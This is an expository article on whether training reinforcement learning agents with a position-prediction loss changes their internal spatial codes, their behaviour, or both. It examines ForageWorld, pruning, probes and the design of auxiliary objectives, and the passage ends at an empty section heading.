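# Dissociating behaviour from learned spatial representations in reinforcement learning agents

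## What an agent does and what its hidden state holds

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act in an environment and giving it a numerical reward that depends on the outcome. Researchers can study the trained agent by watching what it does and by recording the numbers inside its neural network as it acts. Sometimes a change to the training or the network alters the agent's internal representation but not its behaviour, or the reverse. This is called a dissociation.

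Spatial tasks are convenient for studying dissociations because the experimenter always knows the agent's true position and can compare it with what the agent's memory encodes. Researchers sometimes train an agent to predict its position as well as to earn reward. The extra training can make position easy to read from the agent's memory without changing its movement much. Researchers need to measure whether the movement changes, and the result can depend on what they count as behaviour.

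### An agent that sees only its surroundings

Picture an agent on a flat grid of square cells. It can step north, east, south or west, and it faces the way it last stepped. At every time step it receives an observation, here the contents of all cells up to two away in each direction. After every action it receives a reward, say 1 for drinking at a spring and 0 for anything else. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

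$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. Research agents can have an even narrower view of their world. In ForageWorld, the foraging environment that Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, the agent sees 9 by 11 cells of a 96 by 96 arena, about 1% of it.

Suppose there is a spring at the cell where the agent starts, and the agent walks 3 cells east and 2 north. The spring is now out of view, and the agent sees only grass. It might see the same grass after walking 3 cells west and 2 south, but then the way back would be east and north instead of west and south. A rule that chooses an action from the current view alone can't be right in both places. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes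 the general point that under a partial view, the latest observation and action are no longer enough to predict the next observation and reward, so the agent has to act on its history.

That history grows with every step. A recurrent network compresses it into a vector of fixed length, the hidden state, and carries that vector forward:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the new observation and $a_{t-1}$ the last action. (Some designs leave out the action, so the network has to infer the agent's movement from other cues, such as shifts in the view.) Two small output layers, or heads, read the hidden state. The policy head gives each action a probability, perhaps 0.55 for west, 0.35 for south and 0.05 for each of the others. The value head gives a single number estimating the return still to come. During training, the algorithm makes actions more probable if they turned out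 better than this estimate, but the value head does not choose actions. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the agent's only memory of the current episode is its hidden state.

Some of the early agents that learned to navigate 3D mazes were not directly trained to work out their position or make a map. Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, therefore did not take a good score as proof that an agent had learned to do either.

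### Position, and ways of getting at it

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss. A reward-only agent is trained only on the loss from the reward objective, $L_{\text{RL}}$. An auxiliary loss is an additional loss computed from the same network and added with a weight $\lambda$, giving $L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$. A position loss is an auxiliary loss that penalises errors in the agent's prediction of its own position. It needs an extra head that reads the hidden state and outputs two coordinates. If the agent is at (3, 2) and the head outputs (2, 2), the squared error is 1. Training reduces this error by adjusting the head and the weights that produce the hidden state, and the policy shares those weights. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that no theory guarantees that adding an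 auxiliary loss helps the main task. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, used a variant in which the head fills in a text template with the agent's position, heading, goal, last action and inventory. They point out that auxiliary heads play no part in acting after training, so any effect of a position loss on behaviour must come through the shared weights.

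Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Each step east adds (1, 0) and each step north adds (0, 1), so 3 steps east and 2 north, in any order, come to (3, 2). Reversing the signs gives the way home, (−3, −2), a straight-line distance of about 3.6 cells. Desert ants do something similar on salt flats with almost no landmarks. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which ants were carried from a feeding site to the nest entrance. The ants ran off in the direction that would have led home from the feeder, although the nest was right there. The method's weakness is that errors also add up. According to the review *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location*, hamsters in the dark manage about three circuits of an enclosure before they can no longer head straight for the nest. In a grid world,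 an agent that counted a step blocked by a rock as a real one would be off by a cell from then on.

The pair (3, 2) is an allocentric position, meaning one relative to a fixed point in the world. An egocentric position is relative to the agent's own body. The agent's position relative to itself is always zero, so the useful egocentric quantity is the position of something else, such as the starting cell. If the agent's last step was north, the start lies 3 cells to the left and 2 behind. If the last step was east, the start lies 3 behind and 2 to the right. The allocentric position is (3, 2) in both cases. In *Challenges for identifying the neural mechanisms that support spatial navigation*, Wolbers and Wiener (2014) say that a main difference between the two frames is that turning on the spot changes the egocentric directions of objects but not the allocentric ones. They also warn that most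 real environments offer no obvious origin for an allocentric frame. In a grid world, the experimenter can use the starting cell or a corner of the map as the origin.

A probe, or decoder, is a simple model that researchers fit after training to predict some variable from the hidden state. A probe for position can be as simple as $\hat{p} = A h + b$. The researchers run the agent with its weights frozen, record hidden states and true positions, choose $A$ and $b$ to fit part of the recording, and test on the rest. A position head is similar, but its errors change the agent during training, while the probe's errors do not. If the probe outputs roughly (3, 2) when the agent is there, and is about as accurate elsewhere, the hidden state contains a position code, meaning a pattern from which a probe can recover position. The term does not imply that the policy uses the pattern. *Understanding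 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that a probe may succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with its target. For example, if an agent always walks outward at first, a probe could predict its distance from the start during that period from a hidden state that only tracks elapsed time.

### Three meanings of "the same behaviour"

Total reward is the coarsest measure of behaviour. Ten different five-step routes lead from the start to the cell at (3, 2), and if there is food there, all ten earn the same reward. In a game like Pong, a high score reveals a good deal about how the agent plays, because there is essentially one way to get it. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in a later summary also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, contrast this with foraging, where many strategies earn a good enough reward and the score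 doesn't show which one the agent has learned.

Movement patterns describe behaviour in finer detail. Researchers measure them with statistics such as how far the agent strays from its start, how much of the arena it covers and how often it returns to a place. Two agents can match on these statistics but take individual steps for different reasons. Suppose one agent goes east first whenever a predator stands to the north, and another goes east first equally often but at random. A map of visited cells might not tell them apart. Agents with matching maps can also earn different rewards, because one bad step next to a predator can end an episode without changing the map much.

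The most demanding comparison is between action probabilities given the same history. Researchers feed both agents one recorded sequence of observations and actions, and compare the two sets of probabilities at each step. They have to supply a common history because agents left to themselves soon end up in different places. This is close to what *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) treats as functional similarity, a likeness in how networks turn inputs into outputs. The reason it is the strictest level is easy to see if one writes out the probability of a whole episode, with $H_t$ for the history up to time $t$:

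$$P(\text{episode}) = P(o_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid H_t)\, P(o_{t+1}, r_t \mid H_t, a_t)$$

The environment fixes every factor except $\pi$. If two agents have the same $\pi$ on every history that can occur, they produce the same episodes with the same probabilities, and therefore the same movement patterns and average reward. Agents with the same movement patterns and average reward can still differ in $\pi$.

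### Three questions about position

Finding a position code in an agent does not show that the agent navigates by it, though people easily assume so. It helps to ask separately whether position can be decoded, whether the policy uses it, and whether the task needs it.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between information that can be decoded from a network and information that its later computations use. Their examples include language models that encode linguistic properties their training task did not require. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the activity representing the objects, but replacing that activity no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers,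 the probe recovered little, but replacing the activity flipped the answer. Testing whether an agent uses information in its hidden state therefore requires an intervention, which means editing that state and checking whether the agent's actions change.

The need for memory is a property of the task, and one can study it without examining any network. Tao and colleagues call a task memory improvable if agents do better when they get more information about the state of the world, other things being roughly equal. In their version of the game Battleship, the simplest observation includes only whether the last shot hit, and a richer one adds a record of all earlier shots. One can test the need for position in the same way, by giving one agent its coordinates as an input, withholding them from another, and comparing the scores. This test can mislead because the type of network can matter more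 than the missing information. On several standard control tasks, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents with some of the state missing beat memoryless agents with all of it.

Some tasks that look spatial can be solved by simpler means than one would expect. In the Morris water maze, a rat in a pool must find a platform just under the surface, and researchers often treat success as the gold standard for allocentric learning. Wolbers and Wiener object that the rat can see all the landmarks from anywhere in the pool and can use them to work out where the platform is, without knowing the rat's own location. Mirowski and colleagues were similarly surprised by a small maze with a fixed goal, where an agent with no memory scored 79 and a recurrent one scored 98. They suggest that the memoryless agent may have reacted to what it saw or followed the walls. In a maze where the goal moved between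 episodes and was hidden in an alcove, the memoryless agent scored 98 and the recurrent one 244.

Their results also show that reward and decoding accuracy cannot be inferred from each other. In the small fixed maze, the best plain recurrent agent scored 110 with a position accuracy of 88.6%, and the best agent with extra inputs and a depth-prediction loss scored 122 with 95.4%. In the maze with the hidden goal, the corresponding agents scored 203 and 269, but accuracy fell from 87.8% to 62.3%. The agents differed in several ways at once, so the comparison provides little evidence about why reward rose while accuracy fell.

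The three questions constrain each other a little. If a task requires information about position, an agent that excels at it must use that information in some form, though a simple probe may miss it. A policy can also use position in a task that other agents solve without it.

### Four outcomes of comparing two agents

Take two agents that differ only in that one had a position loss during training. Comparing them can come out in four ways.

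| | Same position code | Different position code |
|---|---|---|
| **Same behaviour** | No difference on either measure | Representation differs, behaviour does not |
| **Different behaviour** | Behaviour differs, representation does not | Both differ |

Both labels need a measure. For behaviour, this means naming one of the three levels. For the position code, a workable meaning of "same" is that probes of the same kind recover position equally well from both agents. Requiring identical hidden states would be too strict, because even two training runs that differ only in their random seed will generally arrive at different ones. For instance, reordering a network's units changes the hidden-state vector but not the output.

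The two mixed cells are the dissociations, and both are possible in principle. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved for simple two-layer networks that one function can arise from different hidden representations and that one representation can support different functions. The second result is compatible with *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), where representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, because that guarantee concerns what one could extract from the representations. Two agents may hold the same position code but have policy heads that use it differently, so that from (3, 2) one returns to the spring and the other walks on.

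Work on position losses mostly concerns the top right cell, where agents behave the same but encode position differently. The leading candidate for this cell is ForageWorld, where removing the position loss barely changed how agents moved and reduced position decoding to chance, but also lowered performance in large arenas.

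## The ForageWorld experiment with and without a position loss

ForageWorld is a modified version of Craftax, a survival game used as a fast benchmark for reinforcement learning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues built it to study artificial agents with methods from research on foraging animals. They trained a standard agent with a position loss and then changed one part of it at a time, including its memory, its size, its field of view and the position loss itself. The comparison with and without the loss takes up only a few paragraphs and figures in their paper, and how to interpret it depends on details of the task and the agent.

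### The arena and the reward

Every episode takes place in a newly generated arena of 96 by 96 cells. The agent starts at the centre. It observes the 9 by 11 cells around it, its own levels of health, food, drink and energy, and the items it carries. Food comes from cows, which spawn at fixed points and wander off. The arena holds at most 108 cows, so an agent that keeps eating in one patch temporarily empties it and has to look elsewhere. Lakes never run dry. Predators appear near the food patches and chase an agent when they have a clear line of sight. The agent regains energy only by sleeping, which it can do once its energy falls below half, and it can't move while asleep.

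An episode can last up to 100,000 steps but usually ends sooner, when the agent dies. The next episode begins in a different arena, so an agent can't carry over knowledge of where the food is. It has to find the food patches each time and remember them for as long as it lives. Well-trained agents ate about once every 95 steps and slept about a quarter of the time.

The reward at each step depends on the four levels:

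$$R_t = 0.1\,\big(1 + \operatorname{sign}(\text{health}_t - 5) + \operatorname{sign}(\text{food}_t - 5) + \operatorname{sign}(\text{drink}_t - 5) + \operatorname{sign}(\text{energy}_t - 5)\big)$$

Here the sign is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero, and 5 is half of a full level. An agent gets 0.5 per step when all four levels are above half, 0.3 when one is below, 0.1 when two are, −0.1 when three are and −0.3 when all four are. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the reward as positive only when all four levels are above the threshold, which doesn't match their equation. An agent can therefore let its food run low while it avoids a predator and still earn 60% of the maximum reward. This is one reason why quite different behaviours can earn similar rewards. The reward has no term for exploring or for how well the agent knows its position.

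### The agent and its two losses

The agent's memory is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network, with 512 units. At each step the GRU computes a candidate value for every unit and mixes it with the old one:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The gate $z_t$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each unit, and $\odot$ denotes unit-by-unit multiplication. If a unit's gate stays at 0.01, the unit still holds about 60% of its old value after 50 steps. The network can therefore learn to keep some information for a long time and replace other information quickly. This GRU does not receive the last action, so it has to infer the agent's movement from the observations. The whole network has about 6.5 million parameters.

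The researchers trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far one batch of experience can push the policy. In each round, the agent acts for 64 steps in each of 1,024 parallel arenas. For every step, PPO estimates the advantage $A_t$, meaning how much better the action turned out than the value head had predicted. It then adjusts the weights to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

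where $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Suppose the agent went west with probability 0.40 and this turned out well. The objective grows as the probability rises to 0.48, and any further rise gains nothing from this batch. Training ran for 3 billion steps, or about 46,000 rounds, which took one or two days on a single graphics processor. For a long time the agents mostly waited near their starting point. At around 20,000 rounds they fairly abruptly began to travel, so a comparison of two agents' movements has to take them at the same stage of training.

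A small position head predicts the agent's displacement from its starting cell, and the position loss averages the squared error over time steps:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert_2^2\big]$$

The position loss has a weight of 0.025 in the total loss. If the head's estimate is 3 cells too far east and 4 too far north, the squared error is 25, which adds 0.625 to the total. The researchers picked the weight from a range of 0.01 to 1.0 as a compromise between performance and the quality of the position encoding. They therefore tuned the agent partly for position encoding, which disappears when they remove the loss, and a different weight might have made the contrast between the agents with and without the loss larger or smaller.

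Every episode starts at the centre, so displacement from the start differs from position on the map only by a constant. A network that encodes this displacement also has information about how far away the edges are. The agent cannot observe its true position, which is available only to the training procedure.

### What removing the position loss changed

Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that agents trained without the position loss moved much like those trained with it. Their measures include how far agents go from the start early and late in an episode, how evenly they cover the arena and how much their direction of travel varies. They describe the similarity in words, based on plotted curves, and do not state what counts as a small difference. Similar movement patterns also do not establish whether the agents would choose the same actions after the same history.

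The plots for these agents lack the panel that shows the position head's error over training. An agent with no position head would lack this panel whatever its hidden state contained, as the researchers more or less acknowledge in the caption. Yet they titled the figure as evidence that removing the loss removes structured spatial representations.

The evidence about the hidden state comes from a linear decoder fitted after training. Its error was compared with chance, defined as the error of a baseline that uses only the agent's average displacement. In agents with the position loss, the decoder recovered position relative to the start better than chance, up to 50 to 100 steps before or after the hidden state it read. In agents without the loss, it did no better than chance for past or future positions, though their hidden states could still encode position in a form that a linear decoder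 can't recover.

Performance fell in large arenas but not in small ones. The researchers had tried arenas 24 and 48 cells wide before choosing 96 as the hardest test of navigation and memory. The agent's view covers about 17% of the smallest arena, 4% of the middle one and 1% of the largest, so position plausibly matters more in larger arenas. They averaged the curves over five seeds, which is few for judging a modest difference.

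They attribute the drop to the agent's inability to encode position when it trains on the PPO objective alone. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate this cause. To reduce the position loss, the GRU must learn to carry information over long stretches, which could also help the agent remember where it saw cows or predators, even if the policy never used position. A fairer control would be an agent with an auxiliary loss that requires as much memory but has a different target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the position loss was more than a regulariser (something that just keeps training well behaved), but their evidence is the decoding result, which concerns the representation and not the cause of the better performance.

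It isn't clear how the agents without the loss found their way. They probably relied on memory, because an agent with no recurrent network got stuck in local loops and died much sooner. They may have remembered what places looked like, or the rough direction of the last good patch. The researchers could not log the exact locations of all trees, rocks and lakes, which they say limited their study of navigation by landmarks.

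If reward counts as behaviour, the large arenas do not show a dissociation, because both behaviour and representation changed. The small arenas are more promising because performance held up there, but establishing a dissociation would require decoding results from the same arenas.

### Conflicting accounts of the effect on behaviour

The researchers' descriptions of the comparison don't quite agree. In the appendix, they stress how little the movement changed. In the discussion, they write that the position loss improved performance and enhanced predator-related behaviour, and call this a "win-win". For the claim about predators, they cite a figure that follows the agents' behaviour over training. Yet in the caption to the performance curves, they write that the effect of removing the loss does not show in reward curves or predator milestones. They also report the drop in large arenas in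 that caption, so perhaps they mean that the curves don't show why it happens.

In their April 2026 summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Simmons-Edler and colleagues go further, writing that the position loss "induces complex, animal-like behavior". They also repeat that it improves performance in the largest arenas. If the loss induces the animal-like behaviour, agents without it should move quite differently, but according to the appendix, they don't. The summary and the appendix would be compatible if "behavior" meant something other than movement patterns, such as success at surviving, but that seems an unlikely reading of the phrase.

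Outside readers have treated the performance result as the main one. In *Forager*, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) introduce a lighter foraging environment for agents that never stop learning. They write that PPO with a recurrent network was highly effective in ForageWorld but required many parallel environments and access to the agent's true position through the auxiliary loss. "Required" is too strong for the position loss, because agents without it did as well in small arenas.

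*Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents* (Berg, 2025), a master's thesis by one of the ForageWorld researchers, reports a different version of the experiment that gave a larger effect. Berg's agents used an LSTM, another type of gated recurrent network, also with 512 units. They saw 7 by 9 cells, and the position loss had a weight of 0.1, four times as high. Berg compared four agents, with and without the loss and with and without pruning, over more than 80,000 rounds of training. The two with the loss earned higher average returns. He calls the improvement marked but shows it as curves and gives no number. He also reports that agents with the loss ranged significantly farther from the start, and that the loss was the strongest predictor of long survival among the features he varied. He suggests that the loss helps because a sense of position makes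 it easier for an agent to associate resources with places.

An abstract and a poster from the project also describe LSTM agents with the same view. In the abstract, *ForageWorld*, for the neuroscience conference COSYNE, Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) report that agents with the position loss explored more of the environment and represented past and future locations more clearly. The thesis reprints a fuller version, whose figure captions describe training performance as comparable with and without the loss. It also reprints the poster, from the Lyon Neuroscience Research Centre, on which the group reports that agents with the loss explored farther but performed similarly overall.

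| Account | Performance with the loss | Movement with the loss | Position code without the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues, results and appendix (GRU) | Better in large arenas only | Little different | At chance |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues, Kempner summary (GRU) | Better in the largest arenas | More animal-like | Significantly different |
| Berg, main text (LSTM) | Markedly better | Farther from the start | Inaccurate |
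| Badman and colleagues, fuller version with figures (LSTM) | Comparable | Farther from the start | Present but noisier |

In the first row, the GRU's movement stayed about the same with and without the position loss but its performance differed, while the last row, the LSTM result from the abstract, shows nearly the reverse. Neither result shows that the position loss leaves behaviour unchanged at every level, although either could be summarised as "behaviour unchanged" by choosing the measure that stayed about the same.

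The versions differ in network type and view size, and probably in other ways. For instance, the agents start at a random point according to the abstract's captions, but at the centre in the main paper. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy, and nobody has varied them one at a time to find out which does. The safest reading is that a position loss makes position much easier to decode and can affect foraging by an amount that depends on the set-up.

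### Pruning as a cleaner dissociation

A second manipulation in the same paper changed the representation with less sign of a change in behaviour. Simmons-Edler and colleagues pruned the recurrent core by permanently setting the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. Pruning began at step 20,000 of training and aimed for 90% sparsity, a figure they chose because estimates of sparsity in animal brains run from 70% to 94%. A GRU of this size has about 786,000 weights connecting the hidden state back to itself, of which about 79,000 would remain.

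The pruned agents performed about as well as the unpruned agents, and the decoder recovered position from them moderately more accurately. In the discussion, the researchers describe performance and behaviour as substantively unchanged. This comparison is easier to interpret than the one that removed the position loss, because performance did not fall in the 96-cell arena and the agents differed only in their network's connections. Both trained on the same objectives and had the same information about their position.

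The dissociation is modest, though. The hidden states of both agents contain a position code, which is easier to decode in one agent than in the other. The researchers base the claim that behaviour stayed the same on performance curves, which are the coarsest measure. The better decoding might also partly reflect an easier fitting problem. If pruning reduces the activity of many of the 512 units, the decoder's input has fewer irrelevant fluctuations, even if the hidden state contains no more information about position.

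Pruning was harmless only under some conditions. A 128-unit network performed worse after pruning, which suggests that the 512-unit network had spare capacity. In the thesis, Berg found that pruning had little effect on the agent trained with the position loss but slightly hurt the agent trained without it.

Berg also found that 50 of the LSTM's 512 units were enough to decode position almost as accurately as all of them, while the 50 least useful were no better than chance. In the main paper, the units that help decode past positions and those that help decode future ones separate more clearly in pruned networks, but in Berg's thesis they overlap more. Both versions report that pruning makes position easier to decode, so that finding is more secure than any explanation of it.

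### Whether the position code is emergent

In their abstract, Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the agents show planning-like behaviour "purely through emergent dynamics". A property of a trained network is usually called emergent if it arises without the training objective targeting it. The code for current position isn't emergent in this sense, because training penalised the network whenever a small head failed to read the agent's position from the hidden state. Without this penalty, the decoder found nothing. The researchers correctly emphasise that the agent has no world model, meaning no learned simulation of the environment in which it could try out actions, but a network without one can still get its position code from direct supervision.

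The pattern of exploration is a better candidate for emergent behaviour. In a new arena, the agents make widening loops from the start, each in a new direction, and return to it between loops. Later they travel more directly between patches they have already found. The reward contains no bonus for this. The appendix suggests that the agents do the same without the position loss, in which case the demands of survival were enough to produce the pattern. But the Kempner summary suggests that the position loss induces it, which would make it at least partly a product of supervision. The claim that exploration is emergent therefore depends on the finding, based on the comparison of curves, that movement barely changed without the position loss.

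Simmons-Edler and colleagues also point out that the decoder can predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead, although the position loss concerns only the present. They take this as a sign of planning, but knowing the agent's current position already helps a lot. Suppose an agent is 30 cells from its start and typically ends up 12 cells away from its current position after 50 more steps. A decoder that output the current position as its forecast would be off by about 12 cells, while one with no information that output the starting cell would be off by about 30. The first decoder's smaller error would look like evidence of planning, even though it used only the current position.

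A stricter test is to decode the displacement from the agent's current position to its future one. Berg ran this test on the pruned LSTM agent with the position loss, which had the most accurate position code. The error was close to the baseline for nearly all time offsets, and slightly below it only for about the 20 most recent past steps. In the main paper, decoding of position relative to the agent was also at chance. These results are consistent with a hidden state that contains the agent's position but little information about its route ahead that a linear decoder can read. They do not rule out planning in a form that such a decoder would miss.

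A position code that arose from reward alone would be emergent in the ordinary sense. The captions to the COSYNE abstract describe such a code, a noisier "internal map", in agents without the position loss. But the main paper reports that position decoding in such agents is at chance, so the evidence for an emergent position code in ForageWorld is weak.

### What the "uncertainty" term measures

One finding seems to connect the position head directly to the agents' choices. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that agents tended to return to food patches where their position had been more uncertain. They fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 revisit decisions by five agents. The model used an agent's history with a patch, such as how recently it had been there, how many cows it had seen and how often it had met predators, to estimate the odds that it would choose that patch.

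The coefficient for uncertainty was 0.095, with a standard error of 0.025. If the variables are on a standardised scale, as in the COSYNE abstract, an increase of one standard deviation in uncertainty multiplies the odds of a return by $e^{0.095}$, or about 1.10, compared with 1.70 for the number of cows. The effect of uncertainty is small but clearly different from zero, given the reported standard error. However, that standard error is based on the assumption that the decisions were independent, and many came from the same agent in the same arena. In the Kempner summary, the researchers write that the preference appeared only in some runs.

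The name "uncertainty" is misleading because the variable is the position head's error, which the researchers calculated by comparing the head's output with the agent's true position. The head outputs two coordinates and no confidence estimate. A trained agent never receives its true position, so its policy has no access to the error. At most, the policy could respond to something in the hidden state that correlates with it.

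It could also be responding to something else. According to the COSYNE captions, the head's error grows with distance from the start and shrinks again when the agent returns, so patches with a high error will tend to be far from the centre. If agents favour distant patches for some other reason, that preference could show up in the regression as an effect of uncertainty, because distance from the start is not among the variables. The researchers checked whether the variables in the model overlapped too much, but this check can't detect the influence of a variable the model omits.

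Berg suggests that agents may return to such places to improve their sense of position. The position loss gives them no direct incentive to do so, because it trains the network to predict position better wherever the agent is and does not reward actions that reduce the error. A policy could still learn to return if a better sense of position helped the agent survive. But it is hard to establish that the loss causes the preference, because agents without the loss have no position head and so no such error to measure. Testing whether the policy uses the position code at all would require an intervention, which the researchers did not try.

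## Choosing a training objective and attaching it to the agent

The ForageWorld researchers trained their agents to output position coordinates, using the correct coordinates from the simulator as targets. They attached the position head to the recurrent layer and gave its loss a small weight. Each of these choices affects how easily a probe can later read position and how much the agent's behaviour is likely to change. The choice of comparison agent matters just as much, because agents trained on reward alone sometimes develop position codes too.

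Researchers have added auxiliary losses to navigating agents for about a decade. Jaderberg and colleagues (2016) introduced losses based on pixels and rewards, which the agent already observes. In the same year, Mirowski and colleagues trained maze agents to reconstruct depth and to detect when they had returned to a place. Marza, Matignon and colleagues (2021) write in *Teaching Agents how to Map* that both groups wanted better performance from less data. Neither group trained its agents to output coordinates, but Mirowski and colleagues did decode position. In one of their mazes, the agent with the higher reward had the less accurate position code.

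Banino and colleagues (2018) instead trained a recurrent network directly to estimate position by path integration. The network developed units resembling grid cells, neurons in the rodent brain that fire at regularly spaced locations. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) credits Banino and colleagues with showing that such a representation helps a second agent navigate.

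### What the agent has to predict

The most direct target is a pair of coordinates, trained by regression as in ForageWorld. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the head's output is $2(\hat{p} - p)$, so an error of 10 cells pulls on the network ten times as hard as an error of 1 cell. Training therefore concentrates on the worst errors. Regression also handles ambiguity badly. Suppose that, given everything the agent has observed, it is equally likely to be 10 cells east or 10 cells west of its start. The output with the lowest expected squared error is the start itself, where the agent certainly isn't. (The expected error there is 100, against 200 for picking one side.)

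Alternatively, researchers can divide the arena into $K$ places and train the head to pick the right one. The head gives each place a probability, and the loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single time step is

$$L_{\text{aux}} = -\log \hat{p}_k$$

where $k$ is the true place. In the ambiguous case, the head can put 0.5 on each side. The gradient with respect to the head's score for place $i$ is $\hat{p}_i - y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the true place and 0 for the others. It always lies between −1 and 1, so a few bad errors can't dominate. The drawback is precision. If the places are the four quarters of the arena, even a perfect head leaves the agent's location within its quarter open, and mistaking a place for its neighbour costs as much as mistaking it for one at the far end. An agent trained this way may do poorly on a probe for exact coordinates although it learned its target well.

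The target can also be the direction and distance of an object, such as the next goal. This is closer to what the agent needs for choosing a move, but it isn't the same as the agent's position. An agent that knows only that a spring is 5 cells away could be anywhere on a circle around it. Even if it also knows the spring's direction relative to its body, it still needs its heading to work out its allocentric position. Allocentric position may therefore be hard to decode with a probe, even in an agent that tracks objects well.

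Finally, the network can predict future observations, or its own internal encoding of them. Knowing the agent's position helps only if different places lead to different views. In an endless field of grass, the next view is grass wherever the agent stands, so training on this loss doesn't encourage the network to represent position.

### Where the correct answers come from

Position losses usually rely on true coordinates from the simulator, which the agent never observes. Marza and colleagues call this need for privileged information a potential drawback but note that it is readily available in simulation. A robot or an animal would need another source. Predicting future observations avoids the problem because the agent soon receives the observations themselves. Predicting how many steps remain in the episode also avoids it, because the training procedure can count them once the episode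 ends.

Whatever the target's source, the agent must be able to infer the target from its history. It can in principle infer its displacement from the start by path integration, but it may not be able to infer its position relative to the corner of the map. Until an agent placed at a random point in an unfamiliar arena sees a wall, it can't know how far away the corner is, so regression can only train it to output an average. Marza and colleagues handled a similar problem by switching off their direction and distance losses until the object had been in view at least once.

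Using true position as a training target also differs from giving it to the agent as an input. The target is used only during training, so afterwards the agent has to rely on what the network learned. If position is an input, the agent keeps receiving it after training, and a probe that recovers its current position may only be decoding a copy of that input.

### Which layer the head reads

An auxiliary loss can train only the parts of the network that feed into its head. If the head is attached to the recurrent layer, as in ForageWorld, the gradient reaches the memory and can train the network to retain position information over time. If the head is attached to an image encoder that comes before the memory, the loss can improve how the network processes the current view but doesn't train the memory directly.

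The head can also go later in the network, on the branch that leads to the actions. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attached theirs to the last layer before the policy's output, so the auxiliary prediction and the choice of action had to share only 16 units. They also tried the branch that leads to the value estimate and saw no significant change in performance.

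The form of the position head affects how well a linear probe can later decode position. Training with a linear head pushes the network to encode position linearly, so a linear probe will then do well almost by construction, and its success mostly confirms that the training worked. A head with several layers can decode position from a nonlinear encoding, so the loss may fall just as far even if a linear probe does poorly.

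### How much the loss counts

Because the total loss is $L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$, the gradient that updates the network's weights $\theta$ is also a weighted sum:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \nabla_\theta L_{\text{aux}}$$

With a very large $\lambda$ the shared network serves mainly to predict position, and the policy has to make do with what results.

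A weight is hard to interpret without knowing the units of the loss. If researchers measure position in cells and then divide all coordinates by 48, half the width of a 96-cell arena, the squared error shrinks by a factor of 2,304. They would need to raise the weight by the same factor to keep the loss equally strong. The scale of cross-entropy depends on the number of categories. A head that spreads its probability evenly over $K$ categories has a loss of $\log K$. Marza and colleagues gave all three of their losses a weight of 0.25, but the losses had 12, 36 and 2 categories. If predictions were evenly spread at the start of training, the losses would contribute about 0.62, 0.90 and 0.17 to the total on steps where all three apply.

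Researchers also differ in what they tune the weight for. In ForageWorld, it was a compromise between performance and position encoding. In *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, Fang and Stachenfeld (2023) used a small grid search to pick the weight with the best final score. That is reasonable for training a good agent, but it biases a comparison in favour of the agent with the extra loss unless the reward-only agent gets a similar amount of tuning. To test for a dissociation, it seems more informative to train agents at several weights and plot performance and decoding accuracy against the weight. A range of weights over which decoding improves but performance barely changes would show such a dissociation.

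The weight on the auxiliary losses can change during training. For their winning entry in a 2021 navigation challenge, Marza and colleagues trained an agent for 80 million steps with the auxiliary losses and then for 20 million on reward alone. A schedule like this could also show whether a position code survives further training on reward alone. Survival would be only weak evidence that the policy uses the code, since a network can also keep information because nothing overwrites it.

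It would be convenient to know in advance whether a loss will interfere with the main task. One proposal is to compare the directions of the two gradients. After a small step of size $\eta$ along the auxiliary gradient, the reward loss changes by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{RL}} \approx -\eta \lambda\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{RL}} \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{aux}}$$

so gradients that point the same way should help and opposed ones should hurt. Liu and Borisyuk tested this with ten agents per task at eight points in training. The cosine of the angle between the gradients was slightly positive for every supervised task except predicting the remaining steps, and it did not distinguish the tasks that helped from those that didn't. The approximation covers only the immediate effect of one step, whereas a better representation may pay off much later.

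### Measuring the code without shaping it

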